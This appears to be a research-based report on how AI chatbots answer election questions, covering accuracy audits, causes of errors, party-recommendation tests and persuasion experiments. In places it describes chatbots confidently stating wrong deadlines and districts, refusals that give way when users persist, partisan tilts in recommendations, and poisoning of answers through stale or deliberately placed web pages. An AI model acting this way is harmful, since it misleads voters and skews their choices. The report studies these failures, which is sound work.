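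Dewey Digital took its questions word for word from the searches that Google suggests as people type. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. Using a stricter test, the researchers judged that 5.9 percent could cause a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The ISD figure of 12 percent is best compared with the 13.9 percent, because the ISD team counted every outdated or inaccurate answer as potentially misleading.

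Accuracy here also varied widely by assistant. Page Gardner, the founder of Innovating for the Public Good, reports that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. She concluded that AI systems that cannot get simple facts right should not provide them. But refusing to answer has drawbacks too, and in her own study Gardner counts the missing answers in Spanish as a failing.

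The 90 percent figure comes from Forum AI, a startup that evaluates how AI handles news. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of four chatbots on 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, healthcare and other subjects, which produced 12,542 responses. An answer failed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards a party or cited a poor source, such as a foreign state-controlled outlet. On elections, 90 percent of answers failed. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that nearly 36 percent contained a factual error, and almost 52 percent of Grok's did.

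Since 90 percent of the election answers failed but only 36 percent had a factual error, at least 54 percent failed purely because of bias or sourcing. A combined test like this produces a high failure rate even when each part is moderately strict. If the three kinds of flaw occurred independently, bias and poor sourcing would each need to affect only about 60 percent of answers for the total to reach 90 percent. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, nevertheless described the tools in its headline as "wrong 90% of the time".

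The 36 percent figure comes from Forum AI's questions about politics and current events, so it isn't an error rate for voting logistics either. A long answer to one of those questions may contain dozens of claims about candidates, polls and disputes, and one wrong claim is enough for the answer to count as an error. An answer about a registration deadline contains far fewer claims that could be wrong.

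| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Where the answers came from | How often it asked | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten states, many recently changed | Anything wrong, outdated or missing that could trip up a voter | API for five models, consumer chatbot for Meta | Once | 29% in English, of which 12 points were wrong or outdated |
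| States United, second round | Basic questions on voting and candidates in three states | A false statement, with omissions counted separately | Free ChatGPT and Google Search | Repeatedly, over several weeks | 0% |
| Gardner | Voting questions that Google suggests to searchers | A stated fact that was wrong or outdated | Seven products, including Google's search summaries | Over several months | 13.9%, with 5.9% able to mislead |
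| Forum AI | Elections, as part of a broad test on news | A factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | About once per chatbot | 90%, with a factual error in 36% |

The ISD and Dewey Digital figures are the most relevant to our resident, who wants to know where and how to vote in her own town. Both suggest that roughly one answer in eight contains something false or out of date. The States United figure is a better guide to accuracy on the simplest questions, such as the date of the election.

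She could not easily tell which answer was faulty. Forum AI found that the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. In the ISD data, the number of sources a model cited had no clear relation to its accuracy. The two best models were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources, and Gemini, which cited the most. However, only a third of the answers with no sources were complete.

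### Did the auditors test what voters use?

Companies have objected most strongly to testing through the API. The dispute goes back to February 2024, when the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, published an early audit of five models. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a workshop where more than 40 election officials and AI experts posed 26 questions. None of the models gave the correct answer that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls. VOA reported that the reviewers rated 51 percent of the answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful.

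Meta called the findings "meaningless". It told CBS News that the researchers had tested Llama 2, a model for developers, and not the Meta AI assistant that the public uses. Meta said that when it gave Meta AI the same prompts, most responses directed people to information from state election authorities. Google also objected to the researchers' use of the API. Anthropic said it would soon release a new version of its tool to provide accurate voting information.

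A 2024 audit in Germany shows that the objection is partly valid. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, tested Gemini through the API before three state elections and found that between 45 and 60 percent of its answers were inaccurate. But in the browser, Gemini blocked nearly all election questions, so a voter in Brandenburg who used the Gemini website would almost always have received a refusal instead of a wrong answer. The error rate did matter to people using other products built on Gemini's API.

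ISD acknowledges in its limitations that voters may see different answers in the apps, and that its results may not fully reflect the arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic have made with Democracy Works. For example, a score based only on the text of an answer misses the TurboVote banner in Claude's app. The banner gives voters a way to find the right deadline, though it does not correct a wrong one in the answer below it.

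Even so, use of the API cannot account for all the errors. Meta's model was the only one that the ISD team tested in the consumer chatbot, and it had the lowest score in English. The team warns against comparing that score directly with the others, since the procedure differed. But it does show that testing the product people use, as Meta wanted in 2024, does not guarantee a good result. The first round of the States United study also found errors in consumer products. To find out how much the API matters, researchers would need to put the same questions to the same model through both the API and the consumer product, several times each.

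Anthropic also questioned Forum AI's study, asking to review underlying data it could not inspect and saying that it trains Claude to be even-handed. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not comment. Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive, defended independent testing by saying that the companies are otherwise "grading their own homework". That is a good argument for outside audits, but it doesn't address the request for data. Forum AI graded the responses with its own AI model, built with expert advice, so outsiders would need to see the answers and grades to judge whether the model applied the tests sensibly. The ISD team shares its full dataset with researchers who ask.

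### Have the answers improved since 2024?

OpenAI says it has kept improving ChatGPT's answers on elections since 2024, and that the assistant can now search the web and give links. The evidence supports some improvement, but comparing the headline rates exaggerates it. The drop from 51 percent inaccurate in the 2024 test to 6 percent inaccurate and 6 percent outdated in the ISD audit reflects newer models, but also web search, different questions and different definitions. The experts at the 2024 workshop also chose questions they had reason to think were difficult.

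Other 2024 results were already much better than the 51 percent figure. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a study of the 2024 British general election, found that ChatGPT-4o answered correctly 78 percent of the time and a second chatbot 83 percent. Gemini often declined to answer. These British and German studies are among the clearest measurements from outside the United States. There is little comparable evidence on voting logistics from other countries for the 2025 and 2026 elections.

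The two rounds of the States United study provide the best evidence of change over time, because the same organisation asked about registration and election dates both times. Error rates of 7 to 8 percent fell to zero within about four months. The second round covered three states instead of six and added other questions, but these were, if anything, harder. Assistants therefore probably improved at the basics. Isabel Linzer, an elections policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, still advised voters to go to local sources, according to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*.

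In 2024 Gemini refused most election questions, so it made few mistakes but gave little help. In the ISD audit two years later, 84 percent of its answers in English were accurate and complete. The change gave voters a lot of correct information, but also some errors that the refusals had prevented.

To measure a trend reliably, someone would have to ask the same products the same questions at regular intervals and score the answers by the same rules. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI systems influence politics and have a say in that influence. The questions would need some updating as laws change, but a core set, such as how to register and what identification to bring, could stay the same from one election to the next.

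## Why do assistants get election facts wrong, and what reduces the errors?

Audits measure how often assistants get election facts wrong, but companies also need to know what causes the errors to reduce them. An assistant may rely on old training data, fail to search the web, choose a bad page or misapply a good one. A fix for one of these problems may not help with another.

Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested six assistants for the Washington Post. When they asked Google's AI Mode about the ballot at an address in Maryland's 4th congressional district, it put the address in the 5th. It also said Representative Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger there, which was wrong even for the 5th district because Hoyer had announced his retirement in January.

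### How an error gets into an answer

The Hoyer mistake is typical of old training data, which mentions a long-serving representative many times and the retirement only a few times, if at all. Even a model that has learned the newer fact may not use it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined four open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found cases where a model named a former officeholder even though it could name the current one when prompted differently. Putting the date at the start of the prompt corrected 61 to 81 percent of these cases.

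An assistant that searches the web can still give an outdated answer if it doesn't read what it finds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. In one test, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after someone else had taken the job. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none and said yes.

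Luna based 54 percent of its answers on snippets, the few lines of text under each search result. In a controlled test of several models, 6.4 percent of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3 percent of those that cited a page the model had opened. Harder questions might explain part of that gap, so the researchers pasted the right page into the prompt. One model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, but none when it was given the page. A smaller model improved only from 16 errors in 49 to 8.

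Opening a page doesn't help an assistant if the page is out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models outdated official guidance on questions about medicine, law, software and platform policy. Llama and Qwen models abandoned 30 and 37 percent, respectively, of the answers they had got right without the document, even though nobody had told them to trust it. Changing the date in the prompt made little difference. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the two largest models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases.

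Minnesota used to require the witness to an absentee ballot to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but since 2024 it has accepted any adult US citizen. In the ISD audit, 7 of 12 answers about the documents for an absentee ballot were outdated or inaccurate, and many repeated the old witness rule. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to look for outdated pages and old PDFs on their own sites. If an office keeps an old page online, stating at the top when the rule ended would probably help more than giving only the publication date.

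To find a voter's district, software has to match their address against a map of district boundaries. A county can span several districts, and states also redraw their maps. An assistant that only reads web pages may find one that assigns the whole county to a single district, then confidently give that answer to someone who lives in another.

### What the Washington Post found

Schaul and Duncan asked for voter guides for an address in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 guides. The country has roughly 3,100 counties, so each address probably went to only one of the six assistants, which would mean about 500 guides per assistant. Sampling by county also gives a rural county with a few thousand voters the same weight as Los Angeles. Large urban counties usually span several districts, so the typical voter's risk of being given the wrong district may be higher than the average across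 counties.

Some of the guides listed races that did not exist. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, and Amazon's Alexa listed one for Chuck Schumer's seat in New York, though neither seat was up for election in 2026. Claude's list for Wyoming began "Here's what I can confirm" and named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the Senate. Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

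The reporters traced some errors to voter-guide websites, many of them apparently written by AI. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited MyVoteGA, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had put the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and corrected the page. The citation made the answer look better supported, although nobody had checked the district.

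The Ballot Brief, another site produced largely with AI tools, was among the sources the assistants cited most. Its founder says it draws on official records. Such sites have an advantage in search because they can publish a plain page of text for every county, whereas an election office often keeps the same information behind a form that asks for an address. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) calls the result a "data void", in which officials publish little that a machine can read and the assistant uses whatever else is online.

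People can also fill such gaps on purpose. Isabel Linzer, the elections analyst, told CyberScoop that campaigns now think about how to format their material so that AI models pick it up, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Much of this is ordinary publicity, but someone who wants to mislead voters can do the same with false claims. The ISD team tested six models and saw no sign of successful manipulation in the sources they cited, which were mostly government or civic sites. But the ten states it studied get a lot of attention. A county with hardly any coverage would be an easier target, because one page can be enough to cause an error, as a careless one did in Burke County.

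### The trade-off between silence and error

The assistant named the correct congressional district for the address in about 41 percent of the guides. It named no district in 48 percent, and it was wrong in 22 percent of the guides that did name one.

The 48 percent is therefore an omission rate. Wilkins reported both figures correctly in the body of the Futurism article, but the first appears in the subheading as "a nearly 48-percent error rate". About 11 percent of all guides gave a wrong district.

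Claude and Alexa+ made the most errors, naming the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest, but only because they usually named no district. If assistants were ranked by errors alone, one that never answered would come first. Gemini came close to never answering in the audit described in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), when it still refused most election questions and answered only 2 percent of them. ChatGPT answered most of them, but made mistakes such as saying that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory.

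With 78 percent of the named districts right and 22 percent wrong, naming a district is better for voters on balance than silence as long as a wrong answer does less than about three and a half times as much harm as a right one does good (78 divided by 22). The harm is probably smaller than that, because a voter given the wrong district wastes an evening reading about candidates she can't vote for, but the polling place will still give her the correct ballot.

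A wrong registration deadline can do more harm than no answer. A resident who gets no answer will probably look the date up, though some people won't bother. If the assistant gives her a date that is a week too late, she has no reason to check it and may lose her vote. An assistant should therefore be much surer of its facts before it states a deadline than before it names a district.

Leaving information out also does less harm when the assistant says it has done so. If a guide skips a voter's House race without comment, she may think there isn't one. She can look the race up if the guide includes a line such as "Enter your address here to find your House race".

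### What each repair can do

**Web search.** In Anthropic's test, two of its models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of questions about the midterms. Anthropic concluded that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but the test measured only whether a search began. One of the two models, Sonnet 4.6, also had search switched on in the ISD audit, where more than a third of its English answers to ordinary questions fell short.

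Search still makes a large difference. In experiments by Walters and colleagues, it raised models' accuracy in checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. When assistants in the ISD audit answered ordinary questions in Spanish without citing a source, fewer than one in ten answers were complete. Companies could get more from search by having the assistant open the official page before it states a date.

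**Live data.** Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, collects voting information from state and local election offices and supplies it in a form software can read. According to Democracy Works (2026), the data covers races from federal office down to school boards, in places with more than 5,000 people, and staff update it when a polling place moves or a state changes its congressional map. Democracy Works has partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), the Google partnership covers Search, including AI Mode and AI Overviews, with the Gemini app to follow.

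This should prevent many of the errors that come from old pages, because the assistant no longer has to choose among search results. But it only helps with the questions a company uses it for. When OpenAI announced on October 20 that the data was live in ChatGPT, it did not mention congressional districts or candidates, where the voter guides failed. Schaul and Duncan conclude that the partnerships did not prevent significant errors. But the Post published their story on October 24, so the reporters may have run many of their tests before ChatGPT had the data.

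Better evidence may come from Stanford, where researchers plan to compare general models with VoteMate, an assistant built on Democracy Works' ballot data.

The partnerships also have critics. The Daily Wire's *AI giants turn to George Soros funded nonprofit for election information* points out that Democracy Works has received money from Soros's Open Society and from Pierre Omidyar, another liberal billionaire. That funding doesn't make a deadline wrong, and anyone can check the date on the state's website. But some conservative voters may distrust an answer that comes from Democracy Works alone, which is a good reason to show the official page as well.

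In 2024 Anthropic relied on a pop-up that offered to send US users to TurboVote. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* explained that the company did not train its model often enough to give current information about specific elections. The 2026 banner serves much the same purpose, but Claude now usually answers the question too.

A link can expose a wrong answer if the user follows it. When models in the *Retrieved but Not Read* experiments gave an outdated answer and cited a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. But Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) cites research showing that people rarely click on sources after reading an AI summary, so links work best as a backup to an accurate answer.

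**Disclaimers.** Most of the Post's guides included a warning about possible errors or a referral to a state website. The warning often came below hundreds of words of confident, partly wrong detail. Jevin West, who co-founded a University of Washington centre that studies misinformation, told the reporters that disclaimers have limited effect because people don't check. A general warning appears under right and wrong answers alike, so readers can't tell which line to doubt. The ISD team recommends that models express uncertainty about the specific rules that are conditional or have recently changed.

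An assistant can also decline to answer and send the user elsewhere. After the Post contacted Amazon, the company paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. In February 2026, bare lists of links replaced many of Google's AI summaries. States United found that the lists contained nine words of text, down from about 225, while the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. None of the lists recommended the state's official election site. A voter who receives ten links without explanation has to judge the sources herself, and one of them may be a site like MyVoteGA.

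Referring users to a single official tool is much more useful, especially for finding a polling place or district, which depends on the exact address. An assistant with live data has little reason to refer users elsewhere for a statewide deadline.

### How to answer "Can I still register?"

An accurate answer about a registration deadline can still keep someone from voting if it leaves out other ways to register. *AIs serve up ‘garbage’ to questions about voting and elections* describes a 2024 test in which most models told Nevada voters that registration would close weeks before the election. They left out that Nevada has allowed people to register on the day they vote since 2019.

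Suppose our resident asks on October 20, 2026, and that her state closed online and postal registration on October 13 but lets people register at the polls. A good answer would be:

> Yes, you can still register, but now only in person. Online and postal registration for the November 3 election closed on October 13. You can register at your polling place on Election Day if you bring proof of your address, such as a current driver's license or a recent utility bill. These rules were on the Secretary of State's voter registration page today, October 20. That page, linked here, has the full list of accepted documents.

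The answer starts with "yes" because a reader who sees "closed on October 13" first may stop reading. It lists what to bring because she could otherwise make the trip for nothing. The date the information was checked matters if she saves the answer and rereads it on election morning.

If a user hasn't said where they live, the assistant should first ask for their state, as Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* recommends for almost any election question. If the assistant has no live data and can't open the official page, it should link to that page without giving a date.

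## Should an assistant tell someone whom to vote for?

Most assistants refuse at first when someone asks whom to vote for, but often answer if the user tries again. In November 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, asked five assistants this question on behalf of three invented New York voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five declined. After follow-up prompts, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent.

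Researchers criticised refusals that give way when the user persists, because they stop only the people who accept the first answer. The refusal also left the independent without a recommendation, even though independents can't go by the party labels on the ballot as liberals and conservatives often can. This difference in treatment need not come from political bias, since an assistant can match candidates to the label "liberal" but not to "independent".

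In 2024 OpenAI said it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when a user explicitly asked (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026). In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party anyway if pressed. OpenAI's current rules are looser than the 2024 instruction because they let a user ask for a particular viewpoint.

Some voters in 2026 acted on the answers assistants gave them. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes how Robert Siebelink, the Californian with 61 candidates for governor on his ballot, narrowed them down to two Democrats and asked Claude how to vote strategically. He chose Xavier Becerra and finished the whole ballot in under half an hour. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, checked some of Claude's links before voting. He spent an hour on his primary ballot, down from about 20 hours the last time he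 voted. Chris Johnson, the libertarian in Atlanta, got Brad Raffensperger's name from ChatGPT. He felt "a bit lazy" and wasn't sure that everything was correct.

Siebelink called it the most informed voting he had ever done, but confident advice that didn't match his views might have felt just as good. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, had a better check when he used AI to choose school board candidates. He showed his picks to friends who were more involved in local politics, and they agreed with his reasoning. Researchers who want to judge advice on a larger scale need a standard to compare it with, and most have used a tool that is much older than chatbots.

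### How a voting advice application works

A voting advice application is a website that compares a user's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has released one, the Wahl-O-Mat, for every major state, federal and European election since 2002, according to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025). The edition for the 2025 federal election had 38 statements. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on each, and the site ranks the parties by how closely their official positions match the user's answers. People used the Wahl-O-Mat more than 21 million times for the 2021 federal election, according to *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024).

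Suppose two parties are standing for our resident's city council and the site has only four statements. In this example, a party earns 2 points on a statement if it gives the same answer as she does, 1 point if only one of them is neutral, and none if they take opposite sides.

| Statement | Resident | Party A | Party B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the bus service | Agree | Agree | Neutral | 2 | 1 |
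| Open the shelter on the planned site | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | 0 | 2 |
| Raise property tax to repair the roads | Neutral | Neutral | Disagree | 2 | 1 |
| Open the library on Sundays | Agree | Agree | Neutral | 2 | 1 |

Party A earns 6 of the 8 possible points, a match of 75 percent, and Party B earns 5, or 63 percent. But the shelter is going up at the end of her street, so she may want it to count double. If *w* is the weight of a statement and *s* the points a party earns on it, then:

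match = (sum of *w* × *s*) / (sum of *w* × 2)

If the shelter has a weight of 2 and everything else has a weight of 1, the maximum rises to 10 points. Party A still has 6 points (60 percent), and Party B now has 7 (70 percent). Her best match has changed, although neither she nor the parties have changed any positions.

The site's designers make choices that matter just as much. If they counted only identical answers, Party A would win again by 60 percent to 40, even with the shelter statement's weight doubled. If they left out the library statement and weighted the others equally, the parties would tie. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research which found that seemingly small choices like these can substantially change the recommendations of the Swiss application Smartvote. Candidates can also misreport their positions.

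A voting advice application therefore doesn't produce the one correct vote. Its advantage is that the resident can redo the sum, see that the shelter issue decided the result, and object if the site has a party's position wrong. If a chatbot simply ranks the parties, she has no calculation to check. It may add reasons, but the model generates them in the same way as the ranking, and they may not describe how it reached that ranking.

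### What happens when a chatbot does the matching

In the press release *AP warns* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reports comparing four well-known chatbots with two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, before the national election of October 2025. In more than 56 percent of cases the chatbots put one of two parties first, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. One chatbot did so more than 80 percent of the time. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for the alliance.

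Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compared the 56 percent with opinion polls, in which the two parties had 20 and 16 percent. That comparison is weak evidence of bias, because the right share depends on which views the authority entered. The chatbots also almost never put four other parties first, including the Christian Democrats, even when the input exactly matched the views of one of them, which is much stronger evidence.

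The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving it. Few Dutch voters planned to ask for such advice, but younger people were more willing. In a survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 percent of those aged 55 and over.

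Danish researchers found something similar in February and March 2026. They built fictitious voters from the answers that real candidates had given to a voting advice application, and asked several chatbots to recommend a party to each (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never made Venstre, the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. The chatbots' own answers to policy statements placed them at the centre or to the left of it, yet Liberal Alliance is a party of the right. So a chatbot's political leaning, as measured by a questionnaire, does not seem to predict very well which parties it will recommend.

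Atkinson and Saproza ran the most detailed test, using answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each person had stated their position on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change on a scale from 1 to 11, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers uploaded these answers to Gemini 3 Flash in batches of 20 people and asked which party each person should vote for.

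For comparison, they calculated the closest party themselves, using party positions from a survey of political scientists. For each issue, they multiplied the distance between voter and party by the issue's importance to the voter. For example, a voter at 9 on immigration who rates its importance 5 is 10 points away from a party at 7. They then added up the points across all issues, and the party with the smallest total was the best match.

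Gemini chose that party for just under 70 percent of the voters. Following its advice instead of voting as they did would have brought just over half of them closer to their party on the three issues and taken about 12 percent further away. Most of the rest had already voted for the party Gemini named. The average gain equaled about one and a half points on the 11-point scale, on an issue of the highest importance.

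These gains are less impressive than they look. People also vote on pensions, the war in Ukraine or whether they trust the candidate for chancellor, and the formula counts a vote cast for any of those reasons as a poor match. Almost any tool that matched people on three issues would score better on those issues than their real votes did. Comparing Gemini's recommendations with the calculated best match is the fairer test, and Gemini recommended a worse match for nearly a third of voters.

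Its mistakes also favored the far-right AfD. Gemini recommended the party to 29 percent of the sample, while the calculation matched 19 or 20 percent to it and 15 percent said they had voted for it. It recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to under 2 percent, against 5 percent in the calculation. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whose best match was another party on the right, the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and most of the recommendations Die Linke lost went to the SPD. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or that Gemini places the parties differently from the experts, but they can't tell which. If a voting advice application had shown the same tilt, someone could have checked its table of party positions for the cause.

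The Dutch and German chatbots both seem to have identified the voter's side of the political spectrum roughly correctly, but recommended one prominent party on that side too often. This would do little harm in an American general election between one Democrat and one Republican. It could do a lot of harm in a primary, where all the candidates are on the same side, and the voters in the Inquirer's story were mostly asking about primaries.

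One finding in favour of chatbots is that the least politically interested voters stood to gain 43 percent more from Gemini's advice than the most interested, and the least educated 32 percent more than the most educated. Measured against the best match, the advice was about equally good for all these groups, so the difference comes from how they had voted without it. Voting advice applications mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics, but a chatbot people already use for recipes and homework might reach the others.

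### Four policies

A company could have its assistant decline, describe all the candidates evenly, match them to criteria that the user states, or recommend one outright.

Declining makes most sense if the advice is faulty in ways nobody can trace, because a popular assistant repeats the same fault to everyone who asks. Discussing the Dutch test with Euronews (2025), van der Burgt pointed out that chatbots already refuse to help with improvised weapons, and argued for a similar mechanism for voting advice. The comparison is poor because bomb instructions are dangerous when they work, whereas chatbots' voting advice is criticized for not working well enough. The Dutch authority itself describes StemWijzer as a good way to find the party that fits best.

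A refusal is also easy to get around. If ChatGPT won't recommend a candidate for judge, the resident can ask which of the two has opposed cash bail and which has the longer record on the bench. These are factual questions, and the answers may settle her vote. An assistant could avoid influencing her vote only by refusing them too, as Gemini did in 2024.

Describing every candidate evenhandedly leaves the decision with the voter, and it is closest to what Anthropic says it wants from Claude. Some evidence suggests that good information is enough to help voters. Stanford researchers built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and tested it in 2024 with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used the guide reported choosing candidates closer to their own policy preferences than did people who used their usual sources.

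That guide used a curated source. An assistant working from the open web may not even have the full list of candidates, as States United found with ChatGPT and the races for governor. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, told the Times that current tools probably favour candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. An assistant can therefore give two candidates equal space but say much less of substance about one of them. A voter with 61 candidates for governor also wants help narrowing the list, which a balanced paragraph on each would not provide.

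Matching narrows the choice for her, using criteria she has chosen. An assistant that shows its working would list the issues she named, what each candidate has said about them with a link, and how much weight each issue got, then rank the candidates by adding up the points. This makes the ranking much easier to understand because she can check the sum, but the entries could still be wrong. Rand also warns that AI tends to mirror users' biases and to frame candidates' views in terms of the voter's own, so a match may reinforce the resident's mistaken ideas about a candidate instead of correcting them.

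Giving voting advice could also bring a chatbot into the AI Act's high-risk category, according to researchers who spoke to Euronews. A company might well decide that refusing to advise Europeans is cheaper than complying with the high-risk rules, even if matching serves them better.

Finally, an assistant could name a candidate. People have always asked well-informed friends or followed newspaper endorsements, and an adult who asks a direct question has some claim to a direct answer. Without one, they may often have to guess. But a newspaper signs its endorsement, readers know roughly where it stands, and another paper may endorse someone else. An assistant gives its recommendation in private to a great many people, and Rand's research suggests that they may find it persuasive. The advice may also differ from person to person without anyone noticing. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections.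 The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on an MIT project studying such differences. The team considers it too early to draw conclusions about systematic bias, though one of its leaders, Adam Berinsky, already advises against treating AI as a neutral source.

### Three difficult ballots

A nurse who comes off shift the evening before an election may still have a dozen contests to decide. If the assistant refuses to help, she has to guess or skip most of them, and she doesn't have time to read a full description of every candidate. Telling her whom to vote for is fastest, but asking her two or three questions and matching her answers to the candidates in every contest takes only a little longer. Some voting advice applications do this more systematically, by choosing each question based on the user's earlier answers. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* describes how asking fewer questions makes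 the match less accurate. The nurse would probably find the time saved worth the lost accuracy, as long as the assistant marks the contests where candidates matched her answers almost equally well.

Another voter may have conflicting priorities, such as wanting lower taxes and more spending on schools when no candidate offers both. The assistant can't score the candidates without knowing how much each issue matters to him, and if it chooses those weights itself, it has more or less chosen the candidate. In the example above, Party A wins when all four issues count equally and Party B wins when the shelter counts double. An outright recommendation would hide the one trade-off his vote depends on, so it is more useful to explain that trade-off and which candidate each choice favors.

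The assistant could also help him work out what he thinks. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a tool for ballot measures. In one mode, it asks users which values lie behind their reaction and what would change their view. In another, it presents strong arguments against their position. The idea is promising, but the team has only begun to study whether any of this leads to better outcomes for voters.

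The race for county judge is the hardest case. If neither lawyer has said anything in public about bail or sentencing, an assistant has no positions to compare with the voter's, and any ranking it produces is made up. Something similar happened in the Netherlands before the 2026 municipal elections. *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, discusses voting aids that people had built on language models for towns such as Gouda and Leiden. According to the press reports that prompted the questions, the aids gave wrong information and even recommended parties that were not standing. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator took it offline. Heerma, the interior minister, wrote that the tools' answers stay unreliable even under very strict instructions, and that no Dutch authority has the power to act against such tools.

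Heerma's verdict may be too sweeping, because the result depends heavily on what information the assistant has. Rand's school board race was also local and obscure, but he uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked which candidates came closest to his values, so the assistant could work from the candidates' own words. When the resident asks about the judge, the assistant should tell her what it found and what it didn't, and suggest ways to learn more, such as watching a recording of a forum or emailing each candidate. If nothing turns up before she has to vote, it can tell her that she may leave that contest blank and the rest of her ballot will still count.

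## How far can an assistant's answers shift opinions and votes?

A chatbot instructed to argue for a candidate or policy can move people's opinions by about 2 to 12 points on a 100-point scale in a single conversation, which is usually more than a campaign advertisement does. An assistant that just answers questions seems to have a smaller effect, though a slanted answer can still pull people towards one side. Almost all the evidence comes from paid participants, and the main experiments recorded what people said they would do, not how they voted.

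### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The team told the chatbot to stay respectful, rely on facts and tailor its arguments to each person's stated preferences. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

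Science in Poland reports that in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Conversations about the candidates' personalities had less effect. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that about a third of the shift remained a month later.

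The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots moved ratings of the candidates by about ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine. A test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. Most Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump but had probably thought much less about psychedelics, so people may be easier to sway on subjects they know less about. If so, an assistant could influence our resident's choice of county judge more than her choice of president.

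### How to read a shift on a 100-point scale

An average shift of four points can leave every voter on the same side, or it can include more than four voters in a hundred changing sides. Suppose 100 Trump supporters all start at 90 on the scale. If a conversation moves each of them to 86, the average shift is 4 points and all 100 still prefer Trump. If 92 of them stay at 90 and the other eight drop to 40, the average shift is also 4 points, but Trump has lost eight votes.

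Researchers have to ask about votes separately to find out how they changed. Lin and colleagues asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival.

| Election | Chatbot argued for | Extra share who would vote for that candidate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
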